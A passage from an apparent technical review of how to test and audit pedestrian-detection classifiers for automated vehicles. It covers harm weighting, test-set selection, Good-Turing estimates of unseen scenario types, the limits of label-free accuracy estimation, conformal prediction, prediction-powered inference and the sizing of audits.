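Suppose an error at a tunnel exit in low sun does 100 units of harm and an error elsewhere does one. If a classifier makes two errors at these tunnel exits and about 100 elsewhere in 10,000 field inputs, the tunnel-exit errors cause 200 units of harm and the others cause about 100. The tunnel exits then account for about 2% of the errors but about two-thirds of the harm.

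These weights can change which of two classifiers is the better choice. A second classifier is wrong on 1.1% of ordinary images and 5% of tunnel exits. Its average error rate is 1.104%, higher than the first classifier's 1.019%, but it causes about 160 units of harm per 10,000 inputs, compared with about 300 for the first.

They also change how many images of the condition a test needs. The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 test images for the first classifier.

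| Tunnel-exit images | Standard error of the error rate | Standard error of the harm per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (field proportion) | 0.10 points | 127 units |
| 500 | 0.10 points | 21 units |
| 2,870 | 0.12 points | 14 units |

The last row is the best allocation for estimating harm, but the best one for estimating the error rate would include only about 40 tunnel exits. The two views therefore differ in large part because they concern different quantities. A tester who wants both estimates should apply two sets of weights to the same results.

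The figure of 100 is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If an error at a tunnel exit does only ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, tunnel exits account for 17% of the total harm. The right figure depends on the vehicle's speed, whether the classifier finds the pedestrian in the next frame, and what the planning software does in the meantime, so engineers can't determine it from the images.

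### Combinatorial selection against field frequencies

Wiesbrock argues in his 2026 report that even rough field frequencies give much better results than combinatorial selection. He cites experiments by Grube and colleagues, who compared combinatorial test sets with sets drawn from a probabilistic model of the operating domain. Wiesbrock and Großmann, who both took part in that work, describe two such experiments.

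In one study, researchers used CenterNet, an object detector, and training images from the COCO dataset, which they sorted by a simple scheme of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They chose test sets that covered every combination of two, three or four settings and compared them with random selections of the same size, repeating each series. As the coverage requirement became stricter, the test sets resembled the training data less. The researchers concluded that combinatorial testing would never reproduce the developer's quality figures.

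The other was the pedestrian-attribute experiment described under the first view. Accuracy on selections based on label frequencies was closer to the developer's accuracy than accuracy on an even spread over the combinations. The published account plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers.

The main result is predictable from simple arithmetic. If a tester split the images evenly between tunnel exits and everything else, the first classifier would have an unweighted error rate of 10.5%, ten times its field error rate. A selection in the dataset's own proportions must match the dataset's accuracy, apart from chance. The experiments therefore confirm that an unweighted average over an even test set is a bad estimate of the field error rate. They don't show which selection exposes more weaknesses, because the only measure used was how close each selection came to the developer's figure.

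Wiesbrock also describes how to correct the results of a combinatorial test. The tester assigns each existing case to a class in the model of the operating domain, then weights the results as in the tunnel-exit example. This requires test cases in every class that occurs with non-negligible probability, and the tester has to recalculate the statistical significance. Wiesbrock's objection therefore applies to unweighted results and doesn't rule out choosing cases deliberately.

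Those who test for coverage can reply that they are checking whether the test set includes conditions such as tunnel exits in low sun at all, not trying to reproduce an average. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a method based on set theory rather than probability theory, which looks for differences between sets instead of distances between distributions. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adds the practical argument that developers can't feasibly test on datasets that cover every real situation in order to measure something like the rate of missed objects, so they have to limit the data and make sure it covers the critical inputs.

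This reply is strongest when testers have a reason to expect failures in a particular condition. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group can't in general be shown to find more failures than choosing inputs at random. The division helps when it follows a hypothesis about defects, for example that certain weather makes a sensor less accurate. Low sun at a tunnel exit fits such a hypothesis much better than an arbitrary grid of thousands of combinations.

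### Estimating the share of unseen types

Weighting and oversampling don't help with a condition that nobody has recorded, but the number of conditions recorded only once gives a rough idea of how common the unrecorded ones are in total.

Suppose a team sorts $n$ independent field scenes into types, and $f_1$ of the types occur exactly once. If the team sets one scene aside at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other $n-1$ scenes is $f_1/n$, because this happens only when the scene is the sole example of its type. Since the scene set aside is a random draw from the field, $f_1/n$ also estimates the chance that the next scene will be of a new type.

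The algebra confirms this. If type $x$ has probability $p_x$, it occurs exactly once with probability $n p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, so

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x\,(1-p_x)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the probability of a type multiplied by the chance that it appears in none of $n-1$ scenes. The sum is therefore the expected total probability of the types still unseen after $n-1$ scenes. After $n$ scenes the exponent would be $n$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 scenes, the bias is less than 0.004 percentage points.

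The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the share of field scenes whose type is missing from the sample. It divides the number of types seen only once by the total number of scenes. With 30 such types in 10,000 scenes, the estimated unseen share is 0.3%, with a typical error of roughly 0.1 points. Even if the classifier were wrong on every unseen type, those errors would add no more than about 0.3 points to its field error rate, but that is three times a claimed total of 1 error in 1,000. The estimate doesn't identify the unseen types or show how the classifier would perform on them.

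### Types and independence

The estimated unseen share depends on how finely the team divides the scenes. It will be zero if the team uses only two types, day and night, because there will be no singletons, and 100% if the team treats every scene as unique, because there will be 10,000 singletons. Measures of coverage have the same weakness. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", are enough for a perfect score on one of its measures.

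This estimate, like a coverage measure, can miss an unlisted factor such as lens dirt, because the image still counts as a familiar type. The estimate may reflect unlisted conditions only if annotators describe anything unusual they notice instead of choosing from a fixed list, and even then they will miss conditions they can't see.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strongly the definition of a type matters. They extend the idea from types never seen to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and let each type carry a weight for its consequences. Their main data are 1,533 short recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. Defining types by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement raised the share of the data in types with few recordings. Under a still finer division,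 about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings.

They found about the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the agreement as evidence that the method is general. The agreement could equally come from dividing two small samples very finely. The calculation also isn't quite a Good-Turing estimate, because they use each type's observed share as its probability. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, observed shares leave no probability for unseen types. The 95% is therefore the share of recordings that belong to rarely recorded types.

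Dependence between observations makes the estimated unseen share too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose the team saves two neighbouring frames from each of its 10,000 scenes and counts frames instead of scenes. Every type now occurs at least twice, so there are no singletons and the estimate falls from 0.3% to zero, although the team has seen nothing new. The motion-sensor recordings have a similar problem, because each five-second recording overlapped the next by two and a half seconds.

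To estimate how often new road video will show an unseen type of scene, a team can set aside whole drives instead of single scenes. It counts the scenes whose type occurs on only one drive and divides by the total number of scenes. If 180 of 10,000 scenes belong to such types, the estimate is 1.8%, however many times each type appears on its drive. The estimate requires the drives to be independent and to represent the field.

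### When a list of driving scenarios is complete

Hauer and colleagues treat the problem for driving as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random packets a collector must open to get every card in a set. They add one hypothetical undiscovered scenario type to the known types, give it a probability, and simulate how many scenarios a team must record for a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once. If the team has recorded more than that and found no new type, it treats its list as complete.

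| Probability of the hypothetical type | Motorway, 15 known types | City, 30 known types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 scenarios | 46,007 scenarios |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 scenarios | 47,876 scenarios |

Both sets of known types in the table are fictional. Two other sets, one fictional and one with six types derived from American driving data, gave results close to those in the motorway column.

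The motorway figures are almost the same as those from the zero-failure formula of the first view, because the chance of missing a type of probability $p$ in $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-p)^n$, the same as the chance of getting through $n$ tests without a failure. The city figures are higher mainly because some known types there are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the simulation runs until those appear again. A team in the city would still need only about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of meeting a new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

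If the team built its list from the same scenarios, the method rules out any single common unlisted type but doesn't limit the total probability of rare ones. Suppose 300 types each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so together they make up 0.3% of driving. In 3,000 scenarios the team would meet and list about nine of them, leaving about 291 unlisted. The Good-Turing estimate does capture that total, because nearly all of the nine would be seen only once, and 9/3,000 is 0.3%. If the team fixed its list beforehand and met nothing new in 3,000 scenarios, it could be 95% confident that all the unlisted types together make up less than 0.1% of driving. Both methods assume independent observations, and Hauer and colleagues also require data from the whole intended driving task, not from one stretch of motorway.

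*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same check to categories that a neural network finds by grouping similar motorway scenarios. With more categories, each one is rarer, so the team needs more data to call the list complete. Merging categories reduces the data needed, but the scenarios within each category then differ more.

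### What testing by mileage adds

Driving on ordinary roads exposes a vehicle to conditions that nobody has listed in advance. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* reports that the evidence ISO 21448 requires about unknown scenarios has to come from statistical testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe testing chosen scenarios as more efficient than testing by mileage, because it concentrates on high-risk situations. They add that fundamental questions remain about when to stop such tests and how to estimate the remaining risk.

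An article from the University of York uses German crash statistics, which give an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does at least as well, testers would have to drive it 11.6 million kilometres without a collision, and start again after every change to the system or its environment.

Even 11.6 million kilometres of driving could leave a perception weakness undetected. Suppose the vehicle encounters a pedestrian every 10 kilometres, one encounter in 1,000 is at a tunnel exit in low sun, and the classifier misses 20% of the pedestrians there. Over that distance it would miss about 232 pedestrians. If one miss in 500 led to a collision, the vehicle would have a 63% chance of finishing without a collision from this cause. Collisions should also be weighted by severity, since hitting a pedestrian is far worse than denting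 a bumper.

Annotators can learn much more from the same kilometres by examining a random sample of the recordings. They can count misses that didn't lead to a collision, measure how common each condition is, and check the Good-Turing estimate. If the unseen share is 0.3%, about 30 of the next 10,000 independent scenes should be of types missing from the first 10,000. If 200 are of new types, the first scenes were probably less independent than the team assumed, or the vehicles have started driving somewhere new.

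## What can be known without labels from the field

The third view's methods for estimating field accuracy from unlabelled images all assume that something stays the same between the test and the field. Without such an assumption, a team can't determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images, however many it collects.

### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a vehicle with a pedestrian classifier starts operating in a new town. About 90% of the images there resemble the test images, and the classifier labels 95% of those correctly. The other 10% show blurred upright shapes at dusk, unlike anything in the test set, and the classifier labels them all "no pedestrian". Those shapes could all be bollards, or they could all be people.

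| Share of all images | Shapes are bollards | Shapes are people |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, classified correctly | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Shapes at dusk, classified correctly | 10% | 0% |
| Field accuracy | 95.5% | 85.5% |

The camera records the same images in both worlds, and the classifier gives the same outputs with the same confidence. Any estimate calculated from the images and outputs is therefore the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. An estimate of 90.5% is off by at most 5 points in either world, but no label-free method can do better in both.

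If a share $u$ of field inputs is unfamiliar and accuracy on the rest is $a$, field accuracy lies between $(1-u)a$ and $(1-u)a+u$. More unlabelled inputs give a better estimate of $u$, but the width of the range is still $u$. A classifier with 99.5% accuracy on familiar inputs is certain to reach 99% overall only if at most about 0.5% of inputs are unfamiliar.

Even this range assumes that accuracy on the familiar images hasn't changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* describes a case where the field and test inputs have the same distribution. A label-free method should then estimate no change in accuracy, but the correct labels for those inputs could have changed in any way, so the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

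### The impossibility result

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They suppose that an engineer knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the test population and the distribution of inputs in the field. The engineer can determine the field accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible $P(y\mid x)$ in the field.

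To see why, suppose two different versions of $P(y\mid x)$, called $p$ and $q$, both fit everything the engineer knows. Each version's class probabilities add up to 1, so wherever they differ, some class is more probable under $p$ than under $q$. A classifier that outputs such a class wherever the versions differ is more accurate under $p$ than under $q$, and the engineer can't tell which version is true. The result applies to methods that must work for every classifier. A particular classifier's accuracy can still be determined in some cases, for example if the only doubt is whether a shape is a bollard or a post and the classifier labels it a pedestrian, which is wrong either way.

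No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. From the same data, the estimated accuracy of the pedestrian classifier that flagged 22% of field scenes was 94% assuming label shift and 91.4% assuming covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the inputs of two classes follow overlapping bell curves. Their claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier is slightly too strong, because the rates are equal if the classes are equally common in the test population and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the curves. The impossibility result requires only one classifier for which the rates differ, so it still holds.

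The engineer can estimate field accuracy without field labels by assuming a particular kind of shift. Under covariate shift, $P(y\mid x)$ is the same as in the test population, provided that every kind of field input also occurs there. Under label shift, the engineer can calculate $P(y\mid x)$ from the new class proportions. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range of possible accuracies. If the engineer knows that at least 60% of the shapes at dusk are bollards, field accuracy must be between 91.5% and 95.5%.

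A suitable restriction can greatly improve an estimate. When Zang and colleagues assumed constant class proportions for their sea radar, their optimal-transport estimator's errors mostly stayed below 10 percentage points, even as the mix of classes in the detector's output moved further from the true mix.

### Checking the assumption

Testers can't confirm such a restriction from unlabelled data. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that checking whether $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in two places requires labels from both.

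But unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) explains that under label shift, the field inputs must be a mixture of the test set's class distributions. A classifier that detects 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes must therefore flag between 5% and 90% of field scenes. If it flags 3% of a large sample, something other than the class proportions has changed. In the earlier fog example it flagged 32.5%, which is within that range, so this check would have missed the problem.

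*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) suggests a more sensitive check. The tester weights the test data to match the estimated class proportions, then runs a two-sample test for any remaining difference from the field data. This could well reveal fog, but it can't distinguish the bollards from the people, because the images are the same in both worlds. The paper also warns that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both inputs and labels. The season could be such a variable, since it changes both the light and the number of people outdoors.

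Better estimators don't remove the need for field labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) used average thresholded confidence (ATC) to estimate measures such as sensitivity, the share of a class that a model detects. Using a separate threshold for each class cut the estimates' average error from 17.1 to 8.5 points on artificially altered CIFAR-10 images. Even with this improvement, the method would give the same estimate whether the shapes at dusk were bollards or people.

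### When the population and the data change together

A fleet's images may become darker because customers drive more at night, because a software update has changed the camera's exposure, or because both happened in the same week. More night driving may also change how many pedestrians are present, while a new exposure setting changes only how they look.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using tabular data rather than images. One of their models predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because the software failed to match customers with their listening records. The team simulated each change and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale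 from 0 to 100. The table shows the average error of these estimates in points.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Records went missing | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Importance weighting worked when customers really listened less. When records went missing, it gave extra weight to inactive customers, although many customers with blank records were still listening. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the recorded values change but the outcomes don't, so it worked only when records went missing. When customers listened less and records also went missing, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

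The team's own method reproduces both changes on older data with known labels:

1. Use the system's logs to find out what went wrong. For example, a customer's age may be missing from 60% of current records.
2. Damage the older data in the same way, by deleting the age from 60% of those records and filling the gaps as the live system does.
3. Weight the older records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect.
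4. Run the model on the result and compare its outputs with the known labels.

They tested this on 12 public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift and on data about cancelled subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The population differences were real, but they simulated the faults, which included missing values, outdated records and changed codes. The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

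| Method | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best on other measures too, with a few exceptions. For example, assuming no change gave the smallest error for the F1 score on loans with missing values.

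The main experiments assumed that the team had identified every fault correctly. When four faults occurred together and the team identified only some of them, the error grew with the number left out. In a twelve-week illustration, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The simulated faults didn't cause the fall, and the team doesn't know what did.

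Leest and colleagues did not test the method on images. An engineer could apply a new exposure setting to old test images in the same way, but could not reproduce a fault that nobody had noticed.

### Prediction sets and the audited method

With some labelled field data, conformal prediction can build sets of classes that contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage, for any classifier and any kind of shift.

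Suppose an engineer wants 90% coverage and has 199 labelled field images. She scores each image by 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the right class, and uses the 180th-lowest score as a threshold. For each new image, she forms a set of every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. The method works because the score of the new image's right class is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores, old and new, so it has at least a 180 in 200 chance of being within the threshold. This requires the new image to come from the same population as the 199.

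The 90% is an average, so the sets in the new town could contain the right answer for every familiar image and omit it for every shape at dusk.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, try to find the inputs on which this happens. They split the labelled field data in two. They use one part to train an "audit model", which predicts whether the existing classifier is right about a given input, and the other part to set the thresholds. They combine the two models in either of these ways:

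- **Replace the probabilities.** If the classifier answers "pedestrian" and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for "pedestrian" and 30% for "no pedestrian". The guarantee is still only an average.
- **Group the inputs.** The method divides inputs by the audit model's score and guarantees the chosen coverage in each group.

The team tested both on the Camelyon17 tumour images, with 90% of the images from the hospital used in training and 10% from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled images, every method reached 90% coverage on average. Standard conformal prediction fell well below that on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images with prediction sets of about the same size.

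A poor audit model weakens the protection. Suppose 10% of inputs are unreliable and the audit model puts 1% of all inputs in the wrong group. Zhou and colleagues' theorem then guarantees only 79% coverage on the unreliable inputs instead of 90%. They name the quality of the audit model as the method's main limitation, because a good one is hard to train with very few labels. The method is also limited in practice for a two-class pedestrian classifier, because a set containing both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" gives no information about whether a pedestrian is ahead.

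### Labels for every class

A guarantee for each class separately requires more labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* why old labels and unlabelled field data aren't enough. They construct two worlds with identical field inputs that need different thresholds for the same class. A method without field labels can meet the guarantee for that class in both worlds only by returning unnecessarily large prediction sets in one of them.

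They also tested thresholds taken from old data, with a target of 90% coverage. Each entry below gives the result with one shared threshold, then with a separate threshold for each class.

| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office objects, clip art to photographs | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
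| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, a different dataset | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

Separate thresholds helped greatly with the office objects and hardly at all with human actions. On DomainNet they helped the worst class, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. Nothing in the old data predicted which of these results would occur.

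Han and colleagues calculate how many field labels are needed instead. With $K$ classes, a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ that any class falls short, their method needs at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labels per class, rounded up. With fewer, it has to include that class in every set. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, $m$ is 74, or 4,440 labels in total. At that point the sets are still large. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large.

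For two classes and 99% coverage, the formula gives 437 labels per class. If one scene in fifty contains a pedestrian, annotators would have to examine about 22,000 random scenes to find 437 with pedestrians.

### How many labels an audit needs

Estimating a single error rate takes far fewer labels. If the true error rate is $e$ and the tester wants a 95% margin of $d$, the number of independent random cases is

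$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,e(1-e)}{d^2}.$$

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within 2 points takes 457 cases. Halving the margin takes about four times as many, or 1,825.

Such an audit would easily distinguish the two worlds. Among 457 random images from the new town, the classifier would make about 21 errors if the shapes were bollards and about 66 if they were people. If the team can recognise the unfamiliar images, it can label fewer images by concentrating on those. Labelling 100 random images of the shapes would let it estimate accuracy on them to within about 10 points, and therefore overall accuracy to within about 1 point. But this again assumes that accuracy on familiar images is 95%.

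The images should come from different drives. If they came instead in sequences of 40 frames, with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the team would need about 9,400 frames to match 457 independent ones. The annotators also need better evidence than the classifier had, or they will mislabel the same people as bollards.

### Using predictions to save labels

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed by combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions, and that better predictions make them narrower.

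To apply this to an error rate, a team could run a larger model on the recordings after each drive. Let $g$ be 1 if the larger model disagrees with the vehicle's classifier and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 if the classifier is actually wrong. With $N$ unlabelled images and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(E_i - g_i).$$

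The first average is the rate of disagreement, and the second corrects it with the labelled images. If both samples are random draws from the same field population, the two averages of $g$ cancel in expectation and leave the true error rate, even if the larger model is inaccurate.

Suppose the models disagree on 6% of images, and the vehicle's classifier is the wrong one in two-thirds of those cases. Both models are wrong on another 1% of images. The vehicle's classifier therefore has a true error rate of 4% + 1% = 5%. The correction $E-g$ is 1 when both are wrong (1% of images), −1 when only the larger model is wrong (2%), and 0 otherwise. Its average is −1%, so the estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%. The correction has a variance of 0.030, compared with 0.0475 for $E$ alone. With 100,000 unlabelled images, the team needs about 290 labels instead of 457 for a margin of 2 points.

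Poor predictions can make the interval wider. If the larger model disagreed on a random 10% of images, the team would need about 1,330 labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. One way is to multiply $g$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both averages. With many unlabelled images, the variance is lowest when $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(E,g)/\operatorname{Var}(g)$. This weight is about 0.66 for the useful model, which reduces the requirement to about 225 labels, and zero for the one that disagrees at random, which returns it to 457.

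The unlabelled images have to be real field images. *PERRY* (2025) notes that prediction-powered inference assumes a large set of real observations, and that synthetic observations require a different method. A team therefore can't simply add simulated scenes to the first average.

### Why labelling only flagged cases misleads

Labeling only the images on which the two models disagree would find most of the known errors but miss those on which both models are wrong. In the example, the team would find that the classifier is wrong on two-thirds of the labeled images, or 4% of all images, and would miss the 1% that both models get wrong. Using these labels in the formula would give an even worse estimate, because the average correction would be −33% and the estimated error rate would be 6% − 33% = −27%.

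As in the first view, the team can label a larger share of the disagreements than of the agreements, if it labels a random sample of the agreements and weights the two groups to correct for the uneven sampling.

*Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference* (2024) describes a way to check whether labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population. The tester calculates the same quantity from the predictions in each sample and divides the difference by its standard error. Here the rate of disagreement would be 100% in the labelled sample and 6% in the unlabelled one, so the problem would be obvious. The check could miss a subtler bias, for instance if annotators discard images they can't decide how to label and the models disagree on those no more often than on others.

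Collecting more labels in the same biased way can make a team more likely to choose the worse model. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the choice between two versions of a model. Suppose version A is 1 percentage point more accurate than version B, but the team's selection of images shifts the measured difference by 2 points in B's favour. If the difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.3 per image, the team will wrongly choose B 63% of the time with 100 labels and 95% of the time with 2,500.

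### How often to repeat the audit

An audit covers the period and system its images came from, so a new audit is needed when the camera, the classifier version, the region or the definition of "pedestrian" changes. An extra audit can also be worthwhile when unlabelled images start to look different, but regular audits are still necessary because the correct labels can change while the images stay the same.

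Zhang and colleagues simulated such a change with a program that used occasional labels to choose among several versions of a model. When the program gave old labels full weight, it requested no new ones after the correct labels changed and kept using the version it had already chosen, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. When it reduced the weight of old labels by 10% at each step, accuracy recovered to 67.7%. In a related simulation with regular label checks and at most 120 labels, the program recovered quickly from a sudden change in 92% of runs, but from a gradual one in only 80%. With 160 labels, it recovered from the gradual change in 94%.

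The right interval depends on how fast the error rate changes and how large an increase the team can tolerate. Suppose a team labels 457 random images every month, and the error rate rises steadily by half a point a month from about 5%. The latest month's labels give a margin of error of about 2 points and are two weeks old on average, so the estimate is about 0.25 points too low. Pooling four months halves the margin to 1 point but makes the estimate 1 point too low. Pooling a whole year reduces the margin to about 0.6 points, but the estimate is then 3 points too low.

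Small increases are hard to detect from one audit to the next. Two audits of 457 images can differ by almost 3 points by chance alone. Each audit needs about 2,200 independent images to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%.
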